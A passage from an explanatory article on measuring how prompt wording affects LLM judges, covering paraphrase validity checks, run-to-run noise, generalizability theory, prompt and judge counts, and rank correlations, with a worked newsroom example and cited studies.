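They compared a structured prompt with a free-form one. When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama-3.3-70B, with a correct plan available for reference, the structured prompt raised agreement with the program by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. When QwQ-32B judged plans by the smaller SmolLM3-3B, the structured prompt raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but on hard tasks agreement was 0.8 points higher with the free-form prompt.

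Verma and colleagues describe this as a test of prompt format, but the two prompts differ in more than format. Both request four scores in the same machine-readable layout. The structured prompt defines the four aspects, allows only scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and tells the judge to ignore the values that the agent fills in, such as a date or an amount. The free-form prompt omits the definitions and that instruction, and allows any number from 0 to 1. The program also ignores the filled-in values, so a judge that sensibly marks down a wrong amount would agree with it less. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, and at least part of the gain may come from telling the judge what the program counts.

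A narrower edit in the same work is easier to interpret. The structured prompt tells the judge to give full marks unless it finds a clear violation. For hard tasks without a reference plan, the researchers changed the default score from 1.0 to 0.5. Agreement with the program rose by 1.0 point or less for the three strongest systems, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest, whose faulty plans had benefited from the generous default. Removing this instruction is better classed as a change of criteria, because the instruction determines what the judge should do when in doubt, though Verma and colleagues give its removal as an example of a minor wording change.

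### Checks that a paraphrase must pass

The researchers behind *JudgeSense* wrote a program that checks four properties of their paraphrases:

- Both prompts allow the same set of answers, such as YES and NO or the numbers 1 to 5.
- No answer has opposite meanings in the two prompts.
- Both prompts use the vocabulary of the same construct.
- The prompts are not near-copies of each other.

The first check is for errors that are easy to miss. For example, the summary-scoring prompt printed by Choi and colleagues gives the scale as 1 to 3 in its instructions and 1 to 5 in its answer format. If a structural variant changes the scale on purpose, the evaluator has to drop this check and decide beforehand how the two scales correspond.

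The second check exists because of an error in the first version of *JudgeSense*, which the researchers withdrew after review. Most of its fact-checking prompts used YES for a correct statement. One asked whether the text contained factual errors, so NO meant it was correct. Given the statement "Paris is the capital of France", a perfect judge would answer YES to the usual prompts and NO to the inverted one. The software counted this as a disagreement, which inflated the apparent sensitivity of every judge.

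The mistake came to light because the inverted prompt changed almost the same share of answers for every judge, whereas a real weakness would normally vary from model to model. If a variant changes about the same share of every judge's answers, evaluators should reread it before attributing the changes to a weakness in the judges. Converting the answers to a common direction would correct the count, but the variant would then also test whether a judge can handle a reversed question.

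All twenty prompts in the new version pass the four checks, but the researchers acknowledge that the checks cannot prove that two prompts ask for the same judgement. Nobody independently rated the forty pairs of prompts for equivalence. A check by language models was unanimous, but the models had read the code that generated the pairs and the tests for equivalence, so the researchers disregarded the result as circular. They published all the prompts so that readers can compare them.

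Some differences remain within the pairs. In the relevance task, one prompt introduces the search query 46% of the way through its text and another 9%. Reading level can differ by up to 3.7 school grades. Even "factually correct" and "accurate" may not be exact synonyms for every judge.

Paraphrases should also be equally strict about the format of the reply. Two of the relevance prompts do not tell the judge to reply with only a single letter. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged relevance, the software could not interpret 32.7% of its replies in one half of the comparison and 12.2% in the other. Much of the apparent disagreement may have come from these unreadable replies, and the researchers do not treat the result as evidence about wording.

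### One prompt, three valid variants and an invalid one

The newsroom's original prompt was:

> Rate the coherence of the summary below. In a coherent summary, each sentence follows from the one before it and the whole builds towards a clear point. Use a whole number from 1 to 5, where 1 means the sentences are unrelated and 5 means they form a single connected account. Reply with the number only.

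The first valid variant is a paraphrase:

> Score the summary below for coherence. A summary is coherent when every sentence follows from the previous one and the text as a whole leads to a clear point. Answer only with a whole number from 1 (unrelated sentences) to 5 (a single connected account).

A structural variant asks for reasons before the score:

> Rate the coherence of the summary below. In a coherent summary, each sentence follows from the one before it and the whole builds towards a clear point. First explain in two sentences how well the summary fits this description. Then, on a new line, give a whole number from 1 to 5, where 1 means the sentences are unrelated and 5 means they form a single connected account.

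A variant with different criteria describes coherence through its effect on a reader:

> Rate the coherence of the summary below. A reader of a coherent summary never has to wonder why a sentence comes where it does, and can state its overall point afterwards. Use a whole number from 1 to 5, where 1 means the reader sees no connection between the sentences and 5 means the reader sees how everything fits together. Reply with the number only.

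The next prompt looks just as reasonable, but it is invalid:

> Rate the coherence of the summary below. In a coherent summary, every sentence is well written and the whole covers the main points of the article. Use a whole number from 1 to 5, where 1 means a clumsy summary that misses the point and 5 means a polished and complete one. Reply with the number only.

This prompt would pass all four automatic checks because it uses the same numbers in the same direction, contains the word "coherence" and is not a near-copy. But it asks about the quality of individual sentences and the coverage of the article, which evaluators of summaries usually score separately as fluency and relevance. The judge also can't check coverage, because the prompt doesn't include the article.

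One way to catch such a prompt is to find a text that deserves very different scores under the two versions. Here the editors could shuffle the sentences of a polished, complete summary. The shuffled summary should score low under the original and the three valid variants, but high under the invalid one.

The same test exposes borderline cases. If a prompt defined coherence as staying on one topic, the shuffled summary might still score well, because that definition, unlike the original, ignores order. The newsroom could include the prompt to see whether this difference in definition affects the ranking, but should not report the result as an effect of wording.

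### Two ways to decide the result in advance

An evaluator who chooses variants that are too alike can unintentionally make a result look stable. This can easily happen when someone asks a language model for ten paraphrases and receives ten copies of the original prompt with a few words replaced by synonyms.

Even a varied set of prompts can give false reassurance if the rubric has little effect on the judge's verdicts. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criteria for scoring replies in 1,000 medical conversations and kept the replies unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdicts. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in only 16.8% of cases for one system's replies and 32.2% for another's.

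Those figures probably overstate the problem for current judges, which are much more capable. The reversed criteria also may not have been exact opposites, since a reply that mentions no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose". Still, the method is a useful control. The newsroom could add a prompt that asks for incoherence on the same scale and check that the scores reverse. It should exclude this prompt when it calculates stability, since the scores are supposed to change.

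The opposite mistake is to choose variants so different that any change in the answer is uninformative. The activist's viewpoint in the business-model experiment changed the answer drastically, but that needn't worry a researcher who wants an investor's opinion. Young's classifiers of faithful reasoning would also be poor variants, because one counted mentions of a hint and another checked whether the hint served as a reason.

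Both mistakes are easier to avoid if different people write and vet the variants. The newsroom could give two colleagues its definition of coherence, but not the original prompt, and ask each to write a scoring prompt. A third could then reject any version that asks a different question, before anyone runs the judge. Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five prompts for most labelling tasks, so the set can be small.

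## Separating the effect of wording from random variation

Once the newsroom has valid prompt variants, it can score its summaries with two of them and count how many scores differ. That count overstates the effect of wording, because some scores would also have differed if the newsroom had run the same prompt twice.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary judges that each choose response A over response B half the time. One picks at random under every prompt. The other always chooses A under half of the prompts and always chooses B under the rest. If an evaluator draws two prompts at random and compares the verdicts, either judge will contradict itself about half the time. Repeating the same prompt tells them apart, because the random judge still contradicts itself half the time and the other never does.

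### How often a judge contradicts itself

Yagubyan measured this by showing both OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each of the 29 pairs of strong responses 50 times. A pair's flip rate is the share of trials that went against the judge's most common verdict. The average flip rate was 13.6%.

Most flips came from a minority of pairs. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight pairs above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, and rates above 50% are possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Flips should be rarer when one response is clearly better than the other. The order of the two responses also varied at random between trials, so some flips may reflect a preference for whichever response came first.

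Lowering the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable next word, reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request.

When Yagubyan reworded the prompt, 5 of 20 majority verdicts changed. Each verdict was the majority of 20 trials. In general, a 20-trial majority matched the 50-trial majority about 97% of the time. If the ten questions in the comparison were as stable as the full set, two 20-trial majorities under the same prompt should disagree in roughly 6% of cases, or about one in 20. Most of the five changes therefore probably come from the prompt. With single trials, random variation would have made the same comparison almost impossible to interpret.

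### Subtracting the judge's disagreement with itself

*JudgeSense* builds repeat runs into its measure. Each item goes to the judge four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. Agreement across wordings is the share of items that receive the same answer under both instructions. Repeat agreement is the share that receive the same answer when the instruction is unchanged. The measure is the difference:

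change in agreement = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

A negative result means that rewording the prompt reduces agreement more than running the same prompt again does. The calculation doesn't use human labels, so a judge that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect result.

Claude Haiku rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5 and gave 79.2% of them the same score under both wordings. With the same wording each time, its scores agreed 99.8% of the time. The change in agreement is 0.792 − 0.998 = −0.206, a drop of about 21 percentage points. Because Haiku's scores hardly varied when the prompt stayed the same, nearly all of the changed scores were due to the wording.

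### When a noisy judge looks robust

The subtraction is less informative when the judge is noisy. On the same coherence task, Llama 3 8B agreed with itself across wordings on 66.8% of summaries, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on 62.8% in one of its two sets of results. Llama's repeat agreement was perfect, so its loss was 0.332, the largest in the benchmark. DeepSeek's repeat agreement was only 63.0%, so its loss was 0.002. DeepSeek's scores changed so often under the same prompt that rewording had little agreement left to remove, so its small loss does not show that it is insensitive to wording.

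The algebra shows how this happens. Let p_k be the probability that the judge gives score k under one wording, and q_k the probability under the other. For a single item, the expected loss is:

loss = ½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

Suppose a judge gives a borderline summary a 4 in 60% of runs and a 3 in 40% under one wording, and the reverse under the other. Two runs with the same wording agree 52% of the time, and two runs with different wordings agree 48% of the time. The loss is only 0.04, although the judge's most common score has moved from 4 to 3. If the judge always gave its most common score under each wording, the loss would be 1.00. The formula squares the change in each score's probability, so a moderate change in a noisy judge's scores produces a very small loss.

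Lowering the temperature has much the same effect as making the judge always give its usual score. Feng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-27B with 40 pairs of responses and 48 wordings. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to less than 1%. The wording effect, measured by how far the verdict probabilities differ between prompts, rose from 0.011 to 0.054. It rose less in a Gemma model, and both increases appeared again on 320 new items.

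Perfect agreement between repeated runs at temperature 0 is no evidence that the wording is harmless. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a small pilot in which a judge gave identical scores in two runs. A reliability statistic computed from those runs would be 1.00 however strongly the scores depended on the wording, because the wording never changed.

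Too few repeat runs cause the opposite error and make wording look more important than it is. If an evaluator runs each prompt twice and compares how often each verdict appears, the frequencies will differ by chance even when the prompts are the same. When Feng and colleagues labelled identical prompts as different, the uncorrected measure showed a wording effect of 0.041, although the true effect was zero. Their correction, which compares separate calls with one another as *JudgeSense* does, brought the figure to −0.005.

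The correction also changed which of two judges looked more sensitive. Qwen3.6 scored 0.025 and Gemma 3 scored 0.019 before the correction, but Qwen scored 0.005 and Gemma 0.018 after it. The new order may not hold on other items, because the interval that allows for the choice of items just includes zero.

*JudgeSense* does not interpret any result with repeat agreement below 0.90, to avoid mistaking noise for robustness. This rules out 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. The paper adopted the rule after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect of wording.

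They saw a similar distortion when they ran Claude Haiku through an agent harness (software for running a model as an agent) that sent the summaries in batches of fifty and gave no control over the temperature. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell to 0.560 and repeat agreement fell to 0.684. The loss, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though both kinds of agreement had worsened. Evaluators should therefore do their repeat runs in the same software they use for the real scoring.

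Evaluators should also check that each repeat run produces a new answer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports that the service handling the calls to the judges at first returned saved copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeats. The response identifiers revealed the copies. Otherwise, every judge would have seemed perfectly consistent, and an evaluator comparing prompts would have attributed every change to the wording.

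### What rewording costs on four tasks

The 880 items in *JudgeSense* come from four existing datasets with human labels. Judges decide whether each of 250 statements is correct, rate 250 summaries for coherence, and pick the more relevant of two passages in 250 cases and the better of two chatbot responses in 130. The 25 judges come from eight developers, and all but one ran at temperature 0. The table shows the average loss for the judges whose repeat agreement was at least 0.90.

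| Task | Judges included | Average loss | Reliably above 0.02 when judges are grouped by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | No |

The researchers treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. If every judge counts as independent evidence, the losses on all four tasks are reliably above that threshold. But seven of the judges come from one developer, and models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they are likely to share weaknesses. Grouping the judges by developer, which statisticians call clustering, makes the uncertainty about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. The losses on coherence and factuality are then still reliably above 0.02, but the loss on preference narrowly misses that standard and the loss on relevance misses it by a wide margin.

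The threshold is open to dispute because the researchers chose it after seeing the first judge's results. At 0.05, only coherence would pass. Testing against zero would be easier to defend as a neutral choice, and all four tasks pass that test even with clustering. But passing it shows little, because the expected loss is a sum of squares and is therefore above zero whenever two prompts differ at all in their effect.

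Coherence stands out partly because it is scored on a five-point scale, which leaves more room for inconsistency than a choice between two scores. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the coherence loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That was still the largest of the four losses, but only about a third larger than the loss on factuality. Most of the changes on the original scale were of a single point. For the newsroom, a paraphrase could therefore easily turn one summary's 4 into a 3, while a program's average over 100 summaries might barely move if the increases and decreases cancel out.

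Losses on coherence varied widely between judges, from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3 8B. Among three sizes of Qwen3, larger models were not consistently more stable. The benchmark includes no OpenAI judges. All its figures assume that the paraphrases mean the same thing, which nobody has checked independently.

### Dividing up the variance

*JudgeSense* compares two wordings at a time. An evaluator with several prompts and several runs of each needs to know how much each source of variation contributes and what it would take to reduce it. The evaluator can estimate both with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variance of the scores among its sources.

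Suppose the newsroom scores every summary under every prompt, with at least two runs of each. The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item effect + prompt effect + item-by-prompt effect + residual

The item effect is how much better or worse a summary is than the average one, which is what the newsroom wants to know. The prompt effect is how much a prompt raises or lowers the scores of all the summaries. The item-by-prompt effect appears when a prompt shifts the scores of some summaries more than others. For example, a prompt that stresses the overall point might lower the scores of summaries that stop abruptly and leave the rest unchanged. The residual is the variation between runs and anything else the other terms do not explain.

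Standard statistical software can estimate the variances for items (σ²_i), prompts (σ²_p), the item-by-prompt effect (σ²_ip) and the residual (σ²_e). With only one run per prompt, the software cannot separate σ²_ip from σ²_e, which is another reason to repeat runs.

What counts as error depends on how the newsroom will use the scores. If it only wants to put summaries in order, a prompt that takes half a point off every summary does no harm. Relative error therefore contains only the variance that can reorder items:

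relative error = σ²_ip / n_p + σ²_e / (n_p × n_r)

Here n_p is the number of prompts and n_r is the number of runs of each prompt. If the newsroom publishes only summaries that score at least 4, a harsh prompt does matter. Absolute error adds the variance that moves every score up or down:

absolute error = σ²_p / n_p + relative error

Either kind of error gives a coefficient between 0 and 1, where 1 means that all the variance comes from real differences between items:

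coefficient = σ²_i / (σ²_i + error)

In an invented example, the variances are 1.00 for items, 0.20 for prompts, 0.15 for the item-by-prompt effect and 0.10 for the residual. With one prompt run once, the relative error is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, and the relative coefficient is 1.00 / 1.25 = 0.80. The absolute error also includes the prompt variance of 0.20, so the absolute coefficient is 1.00 / 1.45 = 0.69.

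| Design | Calls per item | Relative error | Relative coefficient | Absolute error | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| One prompt, five runs | 5 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Five prompts, one run each | 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

Running one prompt five times reduces only the residual. Even with unlimited runs, the coefficients could not rise above 0.87 and 0.74, because errors specific to that prompt's wording recur in every run. Running five prompts once each takes the same number of calls and reduces every source of error.

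A coefficient also depends on how much the items differ. If the newsroom's summaries were more alike, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1.00, the same judge and prompt run once would have a relative coefficient of only 0.50. Zhu shows this problem with simulated answers and a related reliability statistic. For a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72%, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality. Evaluators should therefore report the variances alongside any coefficient.

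A high coefficient also does not mean that the scores measure the right thing. If every prompt leads the judge to reward length, the extra marks for long summaries count as real differences between items. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, built such a bias into a set of invented ratings. Neither the reliability figures nor the usual checks of agreement with human raters revealed it. Kishore detected it only by testing whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length.

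### The largest source of variance

When researchers have applied this method to real judges, the choice of judge has usually mattered more than the wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined safety ratings of 141 chatbot responses, using five prompts, three judges and eight runs. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and judges' disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, but the interaction between prompt and judge contributed 12.4%, because the same wording could make one judge harsher and another more lenient.

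*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for larger changes to the prompt. The judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy 1.2%, and the interaction between them 5.6%. Gemma 27B, for instance, gave much lower scores than the other judges under the most basic strategy, but its scores fell within their range under the other strategies. Therefore, an evaluator who has shown that a prompt change is harmless with one judge has to test it again before using another. A newsroom that varies only the prompt may also miss the larger source of error, which is the choice of judge.

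Messing's percentages describe the uncertainty in an average rating. For a single response, variation between runs accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty. Individual ratings varied considerably between runs, but this variation mostly cancelled out over 141 responses and contributed less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the average. A judge's general harshness does not cancel out because it affects every response in the same direction.

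Verma and colleagues likewise found that varying the temperature changed a judge's average agreement with their rule-based program by at most 0.6 percentage points over 3,771 records. The roughly five-point gap between two prompt formats for one of their judges was therefore too large to be random variation.

Anand applied the theory to systems instead of single items, using 350,000 judgements of 42 systems. The study kept the prompt's wording fixed and varied the judges. When judges disagree about which systems are better, asking more questions does not resolve the disagreement. With one judge and unlimited questions, the coefficient can rise only to:

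ceiling = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

Here σ²_s is the variance between systems and σ²_sj is the variance from judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, the ceiling was 0.798 for a panel of six current judges, so a single judge could not reach the conventional standard of 0.80 however many questions were used. The same algebra applies to prompts. If one wording favours the newsroom's system A, scoring another thousand articles under that wording will not remove the advantage.

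Redesigning the prompt improved reliability more than adding judges did. Anand replaced a generic rubric on a 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's own prompt, which has a 1-to-10 scale and includes reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. The wording, scale and reference answers all changed at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to wording alone. It is still a good reason to work on the prompt before running a large sensitivity analysis.

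### How many runs, prompts and judges

The number of runs needed depends on how close the decisions are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, reports that nine of twelve judges needed only one run to reach an absolute coefficient of 0.80 with respect to variation between runs, and the other three needed two. Yagubyan's judges needed 3 trials for the majority verdict to have a 90% chance of matching the 50-trial verdict, and 11 for a 95% chance. For the less stable half of the questions, a 90% chance took 15 trials.

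The two studies use different standards of reliability, but they also scored different material. The essays ranged widely in quality, whereas Yagubyan's pairs were deliberately close in quality. One or two runs should be enough for the newsroom to rank summaries that clearly differ. If it has to choose between two good summaries of the same article, it may need ten or more.

After the first run or two, extra calls are usually better used on other prompts and judges. In Messing's safety data, moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each was projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts, three judges and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%.

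Kishore reaches the same advice using the invented ratings. One prompt, one model and one run gave a relative coefficient of 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, four prompts to 0.84, and two prompts with each of two models to 0.88. These figures are useful as a second worked example, but they follow from variances Kishore chose, so they are not evidence about real judges.

There is no standard number of judges either. With Anand's generic rubric, 30 questions and the six current judges, reaching 0.80 took one judge on the Arena-Hard questions, three on AlpacaEval 2 and five on MT-Bench. Adding a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate to the panel raised the number needed for MT-Bench to 25.

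Measuring the effect of wording takes more prompts than averaging it out. Zhu simulated 200 studies, each with 210 responses and three phrasings, using a judge that always gave a response the same score when the phrasing stayed the same. The absolute coefficient for a single phrasing averaged 0.865, but the middle 90% of the studies ranged from 0.667 to 0.988. A team that ran only one such study could easily conclude that wording hardly matters, or that it matters a great deal. Kishore recommends six to ten vetted paraphrases for a more stable estimate. The three to five prompts that Camuffo and colleagues suggest for labelling tasks are better suited to averaging out the effect of wording.

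One faulty prompt can also distort the estimate. In a separate analysis of multiple-choice tests, which used no judge, Messing left out a prompt that did not ask for a letter as the answer. The remaining four prompts accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. Including the faulty prompt and marking its cut-off answers wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, estimate from data how many prompts are needed. They ran a fairly cheap model on 100 versions of a test's prompts, then drew smaller random sets and looked for the smallest size that usually gave nearly the same mean and variance as all 100. The answer differed between tests and between models. A small Llama model gave a safe upper estimate of the number needed for a larger one, so the preliminary work need not be expensive. However, the method is for models that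 take tests, and a cheap judge may not stand in for a better one in the same way, given how much judges differed in *JudgeSense*.

Messing recommends a small pilot that covers the prompts and judges an evaluator might use. The newsroom could take its three programs' summaries of 20 articles, 60 in all, and score each summary twice with every combination of six prompts and two judges, for a total of 1,440 calls. If most of the error is residual, the newsroom should add runs or articles. If the item-by-prompt variance is large, it should add prompts and read the summaries whose scores changed the most to find out which words in the rubric the judge interprets in different ways.

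## Measuring whether the ranking holds

The newsroom's pilot may find that a new wording changes many individual scores. But the newsroom wants to choose a program, so it also needs to know whether the order of the programs changes. Suppose it has added two more programs and now scores all five on a ten-point scale under three valid prompts. These are the (invented) averages over 100 articles:

| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
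|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.8 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| B | 7.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| C | 7.3 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| D | 5.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| E | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Prompt 1 ranks the systems in the order A, B, C, D, E. Prompt 2 puts C ahead of B, and prompt 3 puts B ahead of A.

### Four ways to compare rankings

Kendall's tau measures how often two prompts agree about which of two systems is better. A pair of systems is concordant if both prompts put the same system ahead, and discordant if they don't:

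tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Five systems make ten pairs. Prompts 1 and 2 disagree only about the order of B and C, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. As *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) explains, tau equals 2p − 1, where p is the chance that a randomly chosen pair has the same order in both rankings. A tau of 0.8 means that the two prompts agree on 90% of pairs.

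Spearman's correlation measures how far systems move up or down. It is the ordinary linear correlation, calculated on ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties:

Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the number of places a system moves and n is the number of systems. Because the formula squares each move, one system that drops four places lowers the correlation more than four systems that each move one place. Between prompts 2 and 3, B moves two places and A and C move one each. The squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

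| Prompts compared | Kendall's tau | Spearman's correlation | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | No |

Kendall's W measures how well all the prompts agree at once. It starts from the sum of the ranks each system receives. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, so its sum is 4, and the sums for B, C, D and E are 6, 8, 12 and 15. If the prompts agreed perfectly, the sums would be spread as widely as possible, at 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If their preferences cancelled out completely, every sum would be 9. W compares the actual spread with the widest possible one:

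W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between the rank sums and their average, and m is the number of prompts. In the example, S is 80, so W is 960 / 1080 = 0.89.

W tends to be higher than tau, and the three taus here average only 0.73. W depends on both the number of rankings, m, and their average Spearman correlation, r: W = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m. Three rankings with an average correlation of zero would therefore still have a W of 0.33. Evaluators shouldn't judge W by a threshold meant for tau, or compare a W from three prompts with a W from ten.

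The simplest check is whether the winner changes. A wins under prompts 1 and 2, but B wins under prompt 3. If the newsroom plans to buy one program, this change matters more to it than any of the correlations, and you can't detect it from a W of 0.89 or from tau. Tau is 0.8 whether the prompts swap B and C or A and B, but only the second swap affects the purchase.

Yilmaz and colleagues designed AP correlation, a variant of tau that gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. For each system below first place, it takes the share of the systems ranked above it that a reference ranking also places above it. It then averages these shares and rescales the average to run from −1 to 1. With prompt 1 as the reference, AP correlation is 0.75 for prompt 2 and 0.5 for prompt 3. If errors are spread evenly through the ranking, AP correlation equals tau on average.

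Their case for it comes from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine tests in the United States. They compared the full evaluation of one year's systems with a smaller one, in which human assessors read only the top six documents from each system. Tau was 0.898 across all the systems but 0.156 among the ten best, so the smaller evaluation was nearly useless for picking the best system. Most of the agreement came from the easier task of telling good systems from bad ones.

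### Testing whether a swap exceeds sampling error

Under prompt 3, B leads A by 0.1 points. A different set of 100 articles might have put A ahead, and the newsroom can estimate how likely that is by resampling its own articles. For each article, it subtracts B's score from A's. It then draws 100 articles at random from its 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It averages their differences, repeats the drawing and averaging 1,000 times, and counts how often A comes out ahead.

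*Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results* (Urbano and Marrero, 2016) uses bootstrap resampling, among other methods, to estimate the chance that a limited set of search queries has put two systems in the wrong order. *Statistical Precision of Information Retrieval Evaluation* validates a bootstrap model on TREC data, where the model accurately predicted how well the results from two random halves of a document collection would agree.

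Suppose the difference between A's and B's scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from article to article. The average difference over 100 articles then has a standard error of 1.5 / √100 = 0.15. A's lead of 0.4 under prompt 1 would reverse in fewer than 1% of the resamples, while B's lead of 0.1 under prompt 3 would reverse in about 25%. The newsroom can say A is better under prompt 1, but under prompt 3 it should call the two systems tied.

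A's lead went from 0.4 under prompt 1 to −0.1 under prompt 3, and this change of 0.5 needs its own test to show whether the wording made a difference. The newsroom should resample articles again, keeping each article's scores under both prompts together, and calculate the change in A's lead each time. If the change has a standard deviation of 1.2 points from article to article, its standard error is 0.12, and a change of 0.5 is far too large to be chance. Prompt 3 therefore favours B relative to prompt 1, but the data don't show whether it does so by enough to put B ahead.

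An evaluator who searches for swaps in the ranking will usually find some. With ten pairs of systems and three pairs of prompts, there are 30 changes to test, and at the usual 5% level one or two would appear statistically significant even if wording had no effect. Deciding in advance which comparisons matter, such as the one between the two leading systems, reduces this risk.

Urbano and Marrero also combine the results for all pairs into one number. If p is the chance that the articles have put a pair of systems in the wrong order, the expected tau between the observed ranking and the ranking on an unlimited supply of similar articles is:

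expected tau = 1 − 4 Σp / (n(n − 1))

Under prompt 1, only the order of B and C is in doubt. If their scores vary as much as A's and B's do, there is a 25% chance that they are in the wrong order. The expected tau is about 0.95. The newsroom's ranking is therefore slightly uncertain even with a fixed prompt.

The estimate is less accurate when there are few items. In 30,000 simulated search tests, the typical error was about 0.065 with ten queries and 0.035 with fifty. The estimates also tended to be too high, and plain resampling overestimated more than the other three methods Urbano and Marrero proposed. An expected tau from a newsroom pilot with 20 articles is therefore probably too high.

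Resampling articles tests only whether the ranking depends on the choice of articles. The order can also change because the judge's scores vary randomly, so the newsroom should check that the order holds when it reruns each prompt.

### Why rankings survive when single verdicts do not

Subasic and colleagues found that paraphrases could change many individual scores and still leave four systems in the same order. This is what one would expect from the way averages work. Each system's average under a prompt is a sum of four parts:

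average = system's overall level + prompt's effect on all systems + prompt's extra effect on this system + item-level noise

When the newsroom subtracts B's average from A's, the prompt's effect on all systems cancels:

A's lead = A's overall lead + how much more the prompt favours A than B + remaining noise

The five systems each score between 0.9 and 1.2 points lower under prompt 2 than under prompt 1. Because the drop is similar for all of them, only B and C, which were 0.1 apart under prompt 1, change places.

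Changes in individual scores also mostly cancel if they go in both directions. Suppose a paraphrase moves 30% of the scores by one point, half of them up and half down. The change in a single summary's score has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. The standard deviation is 0.055 for an average over 100 summaries and about 0.08 for the gap between two systems' averages. A's lead of 0.4 under prompt 1 is five times the standard deviation for the gap, so it would almost certainly survive. With 400 articles, the gap would typically move by only 0.04.

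Now suppose the paraphrase changes just as many of A's scores but always lowers them, because it penalises abrupt endings and A's summaries often stop abruptly. If it doesn't change B's scores, A loses 0.3 points relative to B, which is an interaction between the prompt and the system. Scoring more articles doesn't remove the loss, because A's new summaries will stop abruptly just as often.

An interaction reorders two systems only if it is larger than the gap between them. Averaged over the three prompts, A leads B by 0.33 points, but prompt 3 shifts the gap by 0.43 points in B's favour, which puts B ahead. C leads D by 1.53 points on average, and no prompt changes that lead by more than 0.14, so C stays well ahead under all three. A table of the leads under each prompt is therefore more useful to the newsroom than the ranks, because it shows how close each pair came to swapping.

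### Search-engine tests with assessors who disagreed

Researchers who test search engines faced the same problem decades ago with human judges. To compare the engines, they needed people to decide which documents were relevant to a query, and people often disagreed. Critics argued that results based on one person's opinion of relevance could not be trusted.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether the disagreement mattered. According to slides from NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, 14 assessors produced three independent sets of relevance judgments for each of 48 search topics, one from the topic's primary assessor and two from secondary assessors. Voorhees built many alternative answer keys by choosing one of the three assessors' judgments for each topic, and ranked the competing search systems under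 each key.

The assessors disagreed a great deal. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, put the overlap between their judgments at around 0.4, where 1 would be complete agreement. The rankings of systems still agreed closely, with a mean tau of 0.938 in NIST's summary, though Parry and colleagues list a lower correlation of 0.890 for the study. NIST's summary also reports similar results with other queries, measures of quality and types of assessor. Voorhees concluded that comparisons between systems are stable even though individual judgments are not.

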